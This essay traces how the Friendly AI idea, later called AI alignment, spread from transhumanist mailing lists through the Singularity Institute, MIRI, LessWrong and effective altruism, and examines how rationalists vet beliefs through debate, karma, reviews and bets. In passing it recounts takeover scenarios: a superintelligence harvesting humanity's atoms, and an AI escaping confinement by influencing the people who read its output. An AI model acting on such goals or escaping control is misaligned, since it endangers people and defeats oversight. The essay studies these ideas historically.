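# How Friendly AI and related ideas spread and are vetted in transhumanist and rationalist communities

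## Friendly AI and the communities that carried it

Friendly AI is a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, designed to keep its goals good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, began using the term around 2000 on mailing lists for transhumanists, who want technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. The term reflects a fear that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would destroy humanity, quite possibly without malice. The problem is now usually called AI alignment. People in AI laboratories, charitable foundations and governments take it seriously, and a fairly short chain of websites, books and donors connects them to the early mailing lists.

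### The claims inside the idea

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined the term by conduct. Once an AI can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, its actions should benefit humans and not harm them, and this should stay true however far its abilities grow. The case for working on the problem early rests on five claims:

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
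2. A machine that can improve its own design may do so very quickly.
3. Greater intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
4. Human values are hard to specify well enough for a machine to act on them.
5. The builders must therefore get the goals right before they build the machine.

A person can hold some of these without the rest, and much of the early argument was between people who did.

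The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the lists. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) credits its first clear statement to the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task would design an even better machine. Yudkowsky added reasons to expect this to happen quickly: transistors are faster than neurons, an AI can add hardware, and it can use each improvement to make the next. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes his "default scenario", in which the first AI to rewrite itself gains, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world.

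The demand to get an AI's design right beforehand is so strict because the AI might improve very quickly. People could watch and correct machines that improved over decades, but if the change were over before anyone could react, they would have no chance to fix the first design. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying limited or believing something false, since the AI would outgrow it. He also assumed that nobody could restrain such a machine by force. Many people who shared his interests disagreed with this view. As late as 2005, Bostrom described transhumanists as divided over whether progress in AI would ever bring a sudden change.

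*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the difficulty of specifying values with an example. Somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI follows the request literally, turning the entire solar system into computing hardware and killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky attributed this example to a sceptic and replied that everyone who hears it knows at once that the behaviour is unfriendly. People use a good deal of mental machinery to make such judgements, and an AI that fully understood that machinery might avoid the mistake. He therefore wanted an AI that would follow its programmers' intentions rather than a list of rules, catch their mistakes, and redesign itself if a later researcher showed that the whole approach had been wrong.

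### From the Extropians list to the Singularity Institute

The Extropians were the main transhumanist group online in the 1990s. They leaned libertarian and were very hopeful about technology. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates the founding to 1992, while *Support our future*, the institute's 2006 letter announcing its closure, gives 1990. The institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its magazine or conferences. Bostrom recalled that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and he named the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. He also said the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly".

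Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so the public record is patchy before 1998. Even so, *A double feature on the Extropians* describes going through the archive and being repeatedly surprised by how much of the present debate on AI and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) was already there.

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, was on the list. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement a more academic form, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some of its earlier gatherings. Critics were making that complaint before any of the organisations that now work on AI risk existed.

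In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the list about what a superintelligence would want, taking the opposite sides from those a later reader would expect. Bostrom (1998) held that a superintelligence would be able to work out what humans mean by "good" but would not necessarily care, so people should define a moral system that places great value on human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers, in morals as in everything else, and to leave the conclusions to the machine. He wrote that building in a guarantee of kindness to humans would be immoral. When he asked what would happen if the programmers got the moral system wrong, Bostrom replied, in ruder words, that humanity might be finished.

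A few months later another member, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) asked why not, and argued that if the superintelligence would be even slightly better off with the atoms in human bodies, everyone could die unless people had made sure beforehand that it was ethical.

Yudkowsky (2004), writing to another list, admitted that he had been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, even though people on the Extropians list had challenged him on that point. Relatives and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and he said that arguing against it had made him prone to the mistake about machines. The person who later did most to spread the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals therefore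 began as an opponent of it, while others on the Extropians list already held it.

Yudkowsky's own projects in these years aimed to bring nearer the Singularity, the moment when smarter-than-human minds begin to remake the world. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to reach it as fast as possible. He would approve each subscriber. The list had a subject tag for pointing out errors of reasoning, and a rule that nobody should write "Singularitarians say" without about 80% support in a vote. It excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss those back to the Extropians. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons", and wrote that he would relax the standards for any interested millionaire because the pool of members looked "oversupplied with brains relative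 to money".

Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution in *The Plan to Singularity*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000 and lists Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky as its founders. They named it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Their first aim was to build this AI themselves, but a 2001 notice from the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, already describes the new charity as "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

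### The first readers, 2000 and 2001

Within six weeks of the founding, a member of the Extropians list with the pseudonym Zero Powers started a thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" He did not fear a malignant AI, but he could not see why such a mind would care about humanity's small problems. Another subscriber, xgl (2000), answered that there was no reason to expect anything like gratitude from an engineered mind without parents, siblings or an evolutionary past. Yudkowsky (2000) made the same reply at more length, arguing that Zero Powers had described how he himself would feel in the machine's place, and that he would feel that way because he was an evolved human. In a further message, Yudkowsky wrote that if friendliness to humans turned up among an AI's goals, it would be there "Because the programming team put it there."

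Michael Lorrey, another member, thought that people could keep the machine from gaining power over the physical world. Yudkowsky (2000) answered that even one line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory would let the machine affect the world, because its human readers are part of that world. He added that nobody does "research" in this area: "One gets it right the first time." He argued that a clever enough AI would not make mistakes in changing itself, and that a less clever one would know its limits and help its programmers add safeguards. Zero Powers (2000) thought this sounded like "a very thin line of 'what-ifs.'"

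The list members also wondered what professional AI researchers would think of these ideas. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, guessed that the researchers would consider them premature, like designing a horse and buggy with a windshield for the sound barrier. He added that this was not his own view. Yudkowsky (2000) answered with a joke about the day they build a self-improving horse and buggy.

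Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, had recently attended a talk by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Minsky observed that an AI ordered to prove the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem about primes, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone interfering. Yudkowsky (2000) reported this to the Extropians as a sign of how little Minsky had understood, since it dealt only with the simple case of a subgoal overriding the goal it serves. "I've written him off unless something new pops up," he wrote. Minsky's example closely resembles the Riemann story in *Creating Friendly AI* the following year. Minsky apparently shared a central part of the worry, but Yudkowsky still dismissed him, at least by Yudkowsky's own account, which is the only one in the thread.

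Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a thinking machine, was a more persistent reader. He had been trading comments with Yudkowsky on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list started in February 2000 for discussing superintelligence and its risks. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a moderated "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects over repeating the basics.

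In January 2001 Goertzel read part of the Friendly AI paper in draft and sent back the most developed objection of this period, which he then posted on his site as Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*. He accepted that AIs would lack human aggression and jealousy but doubted that they would stay friendly, and he thought friendliness to humans might sink to "number 5,347 on their priority list". He argued that AIs would come to find each other more interesting than people, much as people find each other more interesting than they find animals. They would compete for computing resources even if they shared a goal, because they would disagree about how to reach it. They would also make altered copies of themselves as experiments, which would be enough to start evolution. In his work with genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by variation and selection, the starting point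 had made little difference to where the population ended up.

Yudkowsky asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself if it could foresee such a result, and suggested that the first AIs able to reproduce without help could make sure their offspring were Friendly too. Goertzel thought this was likely for the first generation but doubted it would still be true of the ninety-ninth.

Three months later the draft went out more widely, when Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, offered the Extropians an "open commentary" version that he was circulating "in the community first". Planned as a small subpaper, it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the work it belonged to. He asked readers to check its FAQ before commenting, in case he had already addressed their point. Ten days earlier Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, had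 told the same mailing list that the institute could now accept tax-deductible donations.

Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001. It opened with praise from Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, and from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. It is not clear that Goertzel had given up his January objection, so his praise is poor evidence that he agreed with the conclusion. But he did draw on the work in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a plan for his next AI system that he showed to SL4 in March 2002. The plan included a goal of maximising friendliness and cited Yudkowsky for the concept.

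Objections to Friendly AI continued. Alex Bokov wrote to the Extropians in October 2001 that governments and large corporations are already superhuman entities and are not friendly. Yudkowsky (2001) denied that they are superhuman, arguing that they are made of humans and are no smarter than humans. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's guidelines in *SIAI critique*, which set off a long discussion on SL4. Goertzel suggested there that the two sides really differed over how fast the Singularity would come.

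These archives show that a proposal drew quick, varied and sometimes probing comments from people who already cared about the subject. They contain no assessment from the wider field of AI research, and they don't record how many readers were persuaded or quietly left.

### From a mailing list to the laboratories

In the winter of 2005–06, Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, backed a fundraiser that matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. He then joined its board of advisers. The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. The journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that about 600 people attended the second, held in San Francisco in September 2007. Goertzel became the institute's director of research that month, but later publicly disagreed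 with its central argument.

Friendly AI reached a larger audience through writing about human reasoning. In November 2006 Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning, and Yudkowsky wrote for it extensively. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community site on the same theme. The rationalist community, people who try to reason better and who took up AI risk early, grew up around the two sites. Readers who came for essays on evidence and probability also found essays on superintelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, many participants in the institute's visiting fellows programme had first heard of it through LessWrong.

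In late 2008, Overcoming Bias also hosted a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve, which the institute later published as a book. Some participants had been active in the earlier communities. For example, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records Wei Dai's participation in the Extropians (1997–2003), SL4 (2002–2008) and LessWrong (from 2009).

At the end of 2010, Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, and another donor matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000. Fortune (2020) traced his concern about AI to his early investment in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. Since DeepMind was founded in 2010, the investment and the donations must have come close together, and it is hard to say which led to the other. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life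 Institute in Massachusetts.

In 2011 Tallinn corresponded with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the Singularity Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. Karnofsky published a critical review of the institute in 2012.

The institute sold the Summit in late 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. By then it had largely turned from publicity to mathematical research. Bostrom, who had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in 2014. The book brought the argument to readers outside transhumanist mailing lists. According to Fortune, Bostrom's views influenced Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind and a funder of Bostrom's institute. Musk helped found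 OpenAI in 2015.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, brought much larger sums. Its largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped create and which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. By July 2022 the total had passed $14.7 million, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the movement's forum.

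According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Dario and Daniela Amodei and others who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. That makes three major laboratories with some tie to the people in this story through an investor, a founder or a phone call, though these ties don't show what persuaded anyone.

### How "Friendly AI" became "alignment"

The name "Friendly AI" lasted until 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled in the LessWrong discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI that year, before anyone had used it in public. Neither Russell nor MIRI liked Bostrom's alternative, "the control problem". Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" in late October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November.

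Russell's phrase was "value alignment". Bensinger explained that MIRI dropped "value" because teaching a machine human values is only part of the problem, and because the phrase can suggest that humans and machines both have values that need reconciling. According to the LessWrong entry *AI alignment*, the word should bring to mind a rocket, which has to be aimed as well as built. While "friendly" described how the finished machine behaves toward people, "aligned" describes whether its builders succeeded in directing it as they intended. The newer term also sounds much less like science fiction.

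The new word then spread through much the same network as the old one. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, a newsletter and a research forum took it up in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors did so in April 2020. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

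### The question

There are four competing accounts of how a belief that developed on a few mailing lists came to be held in laboratories, foundations and governments, and of who checked it along the way. Whether the belief is true is a separate question, since people can reach a true conclusion by copying their friends and a false one by careful argument.

The communities themselves say that their ideas about Friendly AI spread because the arguments were good and won in open debate against anyone who objected. A less flattering explanation is that most believers never checked the arguments and rely on the judgement of a few people they trust. Others say that donors produced what looks like independent agreement by paying for institutes, fellowships and jobs. A fourth explanation is that the ideas spread as a religion or an ideology does, by offering followers a coming end of the world, a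 part to play in it and a community to belong to.

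## The communities' own account, that good arguments win in open debate

People inside these communities say Friendly AI spread because able readers looked for flaws in the arguments, couldn't find any that held up, and changed their minds. Yudkowsky partly fits this account, since he changed his own mind about benevolent superintelligence.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a better example, because he started outside the group with a low opinion of its cause (*Book Review*, 2019). He had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, but he saw runaway AI as a distraction from climate change, and the group's "cultier aspects" repelled him. By 2019 he had drawn much closer. Progress in machine learning had persuaded him that human-level AI might arrive in his lifetime, and AI-risk researchers had begun publishing papers he found interesting. He also reported that rationalists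 "positively relish" challenges that would be fatal to their worldview if they succeeded.

Evidence moved Aaronson part of the way, but friendship seems to have helped. He gave two further reasons, neither of which was an argument about AI. Rationalists had stood by him when other bloggers attacked him over a personal comment, though he said himself that he had learned nothing about AI from the quarrel. He also admired the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, whose constant doubts made the charge of cultishness harder to believe. One reader replied that these were good reasons for joining a social club but weak ones for joining an intellectual movement, especially as Aaronson still didn't know whether AI was a risk worth worrying about.

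The insiders' account requires critics to get a real hearing, even if not every member is a careful reader, and there is a fair amount of evidence that critics do get one. Effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their work, and the movement's forum has separate tags for criticism of its culture, causes and organisations. In October 2013 Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI's leaders. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he began by telling them how often he and two colleagues found themselves calling something MIRI did "a bad strategy". MIRI published a summary of the meeting on its own website the following January, which few charities would do. Still, a critic who is already well known, or who speaks the community's language, can expect a warmer reception than a stranger with the same objection.

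### The written norms

Yudkowsky set out the norms behind this openness in the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning that he wrote mainly between 2006 and 2009. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the essay closest to the insiders' story, describes a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first, anyone would believe the geologist. But if both then produce full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist's reputation adds very little. It mattered only as a sign that good reasons existed.

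Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night. In the same way, truth affects what experts believe only through the evidence and arguments that reach them. For a reader who has the whole argument,

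P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

But the reader has to be able to follow the whole argument. Otherwise the arguments are "just impressive noises", and the speaker's credentials matter as much as before. Yudkowsky also conceded that authority never becomes entirely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and may judge a step by an intuition that took thirty years to acquire.

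A commenter called Robin objected that people rarely publish full technical cases, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter accepted this but thought most people still rely too heavily on authority when they could judge at least some of the arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that his advice fails for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

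Some of the arguments about AI risk seem easier for a general reader to check than others. A patient reader needs no special training to work through the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But how quickly a machine could improve itself depends on facts about computing, brains and economies that few people know well, so a reader who accepts the whole case is probably taking some of it on trust. If many readers do this, their agreement may be little more than an information cascade, in which people copy those before them.

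Yudkowsky worried about groups as well as individual readers. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), he compared a movement to a house in a hot climate, which stays cool only while somebody runs the air conditioning. He argued that any group with an unusual goal, wise or foolish, will drift towards hostility to outsiders and worship of its leaders unless its members keep working against it. He wanted people to ask "How much cultishness and where?" instead of whether a group is a cult. His example was scientific journals, where editors can hide authors' names from reviewers and then measure how well the blinding works.

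*Cultish Countercultishness* (2007) applies this to Yudkowsky's own side. He wrote that both of his favourite causes, powerful AI and rationality, were at risk, and that he worried about it a lot. He warned readers against looking for reassurance, since people who have decided that their group is not a cult will stop watching it. He also told them to judge an idea separately from its followers, because a true idea can attract a cultish following. He wanted each reader to examine the group's reasoning and decide whether to be part of it. That leaves all the checking to newcomers, who are usually the least able to do it. A commenter on the earlier essay had wondered whether people who study bias become more honest or "just become more skilled at rationalising".

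It is debatable how well the warnings worked. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several interviewees said that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. The article also reports that Yudkowsky has little interest in leading one, keeps company with people who disagree with him, and has stayed out of most community-building. But some readers of the Sequences are looking for an authority they can trust, and essays against authority may not stop them from treating Yudkowsky as one.

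Two essays from March 2009 discuss what evidence would show that the training works. In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, Yudkowsky described psychotherapy as a field in which the founders of schools gained followers through charisma and good stories, although experiments found no clear difference between the schools. He argued that anyone who sets up an organised practice needs a control group, an experimental group and statistics.

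In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, Yudkowsky asked how teachers of rationality could meet that standard. The weakest kind of test checks whether reputations are deserved, as when a martial arts master has to fight masters from other schools. A better one lets researchers compare a hundred students of one method with a hundred of another. The hardest to build is a test that an employer or a college could use on individuals, who would have a strong incentive to cheat. Yudkowsky had no test for rationality at any of these levels, and he begged his readers for ideas.

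### The debate of 2008

By then Yudkowsky had already debated Hanson on Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. They took turns writing posts, and readers joined in through the comments.

The debate was about "foom", their word for the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky expected. Hanson opened on 12 November with a post titled "Fund UberTool?", which imagined a company that uses its own tools to make better tools. Such a company might tell investors that it could work in private for a while and then dominate much of the economy. Companies have always used tools to improve tools, and none has taken over the world this way. Hanson asked why an AI project would be different.

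Yudkowsky answered that earlier improvements had never fed back into the process that produced them. Natural selection built brains, but brains did not make natural selection any faster. People have accumulated science and technology, but they still think with the brains that evolution gave them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make further improvements. He also pointed out that fairly modest changes separate human brains from those of other apes, yet humans can do vastly more. By this argument, one project might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours.

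Hanson thought growth had sped up dramatically with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, and that machine intelligence might bring another jump. But he objected to the idea that the jump would happen in one place. He expected the whole economy to accelerate more or less together, because innovations leak, firms trade with each other, and most progress comes from many small improvements. He concluded that the dispute depended on how much a few deep insights into the design of minds could achieve. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a millionfold, and he doubted that this would be enough.

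They also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred concepts that had already worked on past cases, such as the economics of growth. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving mind was too unlike anything in the past for those concepts to apply, and that one had to reason from causes. Their disagreement is hard to settle by argument because each man's method led him to discount the other's evidence.

The debate ended without agreement, which is awkward by the participants' own standards. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. Both men knew the theorem well and spent part of the debate discussing why they still differed.

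According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014. By Hanson's account, 45 people in the audience favoured Yudkowsky and 40 favoured Hanson before the 2011 debate, while afterwards 32 favoured Yudkowsky and 33 favoured Hanson. Twenty fewer people took a side at the end, so the main effect may have been to make the audience less sure. Hanson played down his win, saying that contrarians usually gain ground in such debates.

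In 2013 MIRI published the exchange as a free book of about 730 pages. It includes Hanson's and Yudkowsky's posts in full, with links to readers' comments, as well as a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. MIRI would hardly have published all this if it wanted to hide the best case against its central belief.

The debate's effect on opinion is harder to judge. Yudkowsky admitted in 2022 that AI based on deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. But he took this as a reason to expect reality to be even more extreme, so the admission did not bring him closer to Hanson. Argument apparently did change some other people's minds, although it took years and more than one critic. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, noted that a number of people became much more sympathetic to a slow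 takeoff after later writers published arguments for one. He took this as partial evidence that the early case for a fast takeoff had significant gaps.

### Rationality becomes a group project

In 2008 most members still thought of rationality as a skill a person could learn and use alone. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit founded in 2012, ran workshops on that basis. The results were disappointing. Scott Alexander had pointed out in 2009 that the Sequences had not made their readers noticeably more successful, and by 2014 people who had been to the workshops routinely said the main benefit was the company of other alumni.

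Psychology then had a replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. The Sequences had included some of these findings. Many rationalists concluded that a careful amateur could often spot a bad study, and that publishing the faults helped everybody. The community's centre moved from CFAR to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, and members increasingly described truth-seeking as something people do together. In this view, friends are quick to notice faults that people are bad at noticing in themselves, such as being unfair to somebody they dislike or holding a belief because it flatters them.

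The group version assumes that argument, other things being equal, favours true beliefs over false ones. Its defenders accept that other things are often not equal, since beliefs also spread because they are easy to understand, because admired people hold them, or because a charismatic person argued for them. They reply that these advantages can help any belief, true or false, and that only argument reliably helps the true ones. On this view, silencing people by any means except argument will make the group more wrong.

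Members take open debate seriously and tolerate opinions that would get a person thrown out of most movements. Some of these opinions, about race or women for example, drive away people who would have raised objections of their own, which weakens the debate even by the members' standards.

### Votes and the annual Review

When a community relies on its members to catch errors, the way they register their judgement matters a lot. On LessWrong they do this mainly through karma, the running total of votes that other members have cast on a person's posts and comments. Any member can vote a post up or down, and the site shows well-rated posts to more readers.

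On LessWrong, votes from members with more karma count for more. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new member and two from a member with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, which members can also cast, is worth one point from a new member, six from a member with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000. One strong vote from a member with 500,000 karma can therefore cancel the ordinary votes of sixteen new members.

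The site's developers wanted to keep waves of new users from swamping its culture, as happens on sites where the most popular posts are those that strangers happened to find. Critics answer that the system encourages exaggeration, since anyone who suspects others of overusing strong votes has a reason to overuse them too. EA Forum users had a similar dispute in April 2025 under the title *Vote power should scale with karma*. One participant with a powerful vote thought the gap between a new user's two points and an established user's eight was too wide, while another said weighted votes made moderation sustainable.

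LessWrong asks members to vote for what they want to see more of, so karma doesn't measure truth. Since 2022, comments have also had a separate vote for agreement or disagreement. Members who write what the community likes gain more voting power, which gives them more influence over what becomes popular next.

Karma also records first impressions. To correct for this, the site holds an annual Review, which LessWrong describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It begins only after the year is over, so that the excitement has time to fade. The Review has three stages:

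1. For two weeks, members nominate posts by voting for them. A post needs two positive votes to go further.
2. For a month, members write reviews, saying whether a post still affects their thinking and whether later work has undermined it. A post needs at least one review to reach the final.
3. For two more weeks, members vote again, and the top fifty posts go on a "Best of LessWrong" page.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. According to the site's announcement of the latest round, *Are we full of bullshit?*, a vote of strength 1 uses one point, a vote of 4 uses ten, and a vote of 9 uses forty-five. A voter can cast only eleven votes at the highest strength, so it makes sense to save them for the posts that matter most.

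Ben Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part in the first Review. The latest results, in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, show that members nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those finished the review with a positive score. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The organisers multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so members with the most karma had the most influence over whether that karma was judged to be deserved.

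One commenter on the announcement said the Review "isn't an attempt to falsify" anything, since it looks for the best posts and leaves the worst alone, and suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that members had loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another replied that anyone could get such a list by comparing the highly rated posts with the Review's results. That comparison would catch posts members had stopped admiring, but not a mistake they all still share. A third commenter noticed that the rules discourage hostile reviews, because a post with no reviews stays out of the final and even a scathing review will put it in.

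The review process gives critics some recognition. If a critical review earns ten karma, the site displays it whenever it features the post. Voters in the 2022 review also evidently valued disagreement with Yudkowsky, their best-known writer, though they ranked his posts highest. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* puts his "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and his "Death With Dignity", which treats survival as unlikely, in the top two places. Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" came third, and a post of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk came eighteenth out of 168.

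### Bets, scores and published mistakes

Votes measure opinion, and rationalists have long wanted a test that penalizes people more for being wrong. The simplest is a public bet. Someone who says an event is 75% likely should be willing to risk up to $3 to win $1, and a person who refuses even much better odds may not believe that estimate.

Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky reversed the payments. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The arrangement is clever but a weak test of belief, because doubling the money over thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year, and plenty of people with no fear of AI might borrow on those terms.

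Calibration scoring uses many forecasts instead of one. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, five at 90% and five at 60%:

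| Stated probability | Came true | Penalty per hit | Penalty per miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 3 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The penalties add up to 2.05, for a Brier score of 0.205. The single miss at 90% accounts for about two-fifths of the total, because the score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Saying 99% instead of 90% would have worsened the score to 0.218, while saying 80%, the share of those forecasts that came true, would have improved it to 0.200. Seven of the ten events happened, so someone who said 70% every time would have scored 0.210, almost as good. Ten forecasts give very little evidence of anyone's skill. Measuring it takes dozens or hundreds, on questions that resolve soon enough to be scored.

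Prediction markets combine many people's forecasts. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Hanson has championed these markets for decades. LessWrong has tried letting members bet on which posts will do well in its Review. Those markets reward people for guessing how other members will vote, which is a different skill from noticing that a post is false.

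Some members also publish their errors. According to the summary in *The final book of rationality* (2018), the last part of the Sequences includes Yudkowsky's account of his biggest philosophical blunders. GiveWell has long kept a public page of its mistakes. Publishing errors this way is unusual and probably healthy, but the writers choose which errors to include, and people find it much easier to admit an error once they have replaced it with a better view.

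### What these practices can catch

A written objection like Hanson's tests an argument directly. Bets and calibration scores test a person's judgement, and only on questions with an answer that everyone will accept. Karma and the Review show what members value, with extra weight for those whom other members have already rewarded. The central claims about Friendly AI mostly have to be tested by ordinary argument, much as people did on the mailing lists in 2000, because the event that would settle them either has not happened or would leave nobody to score the predictions.

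Cases in which votes, bets or scores lowered a leader's standing are hard to find. A long record of scored forecasts might do it, but nobody has to keep one, and people can become influential on LessWrong through essays alone. Critical essays have had more effect. In one, Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's record to argue that effective altruists should give less weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. When readers objected, Garfinkel published a list of what he would change. Two commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's argument in one of his examples, so he said he would add caveats to that example or drop it. But he kept his main claim about takeoff speeds, that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough reasons to be very confident of a fast takeoff.

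## The deference account, that most members rely on a few people's judgement

Garfinkel's advice to give Yudkowsky's estimates less weight only made sense because many effective altruists were giving them a lot. The deference account starts from that habit. Most of its supporters are insiders who take AI risk seriously but suspect that few of those around them have checked the arguments for it. Without accusing anyone of dishonesty, they worry that when a thousand people agree, perhaps ten have worked through the arguments and the other 990 are relying on what those ten concluded.

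### How rational people copy each other into a mistake

The standard model of this process is the information cascade, which comes from the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people choose one after another between two options. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see what everyone earlier chose but not why. One of the paper's examples is a manuscript submitted to one academic journal after another. A referee who hears that two other journals have turned it down will lean towards rejecting it too, and if the referee does reject it, the next one will hear of three rejections.

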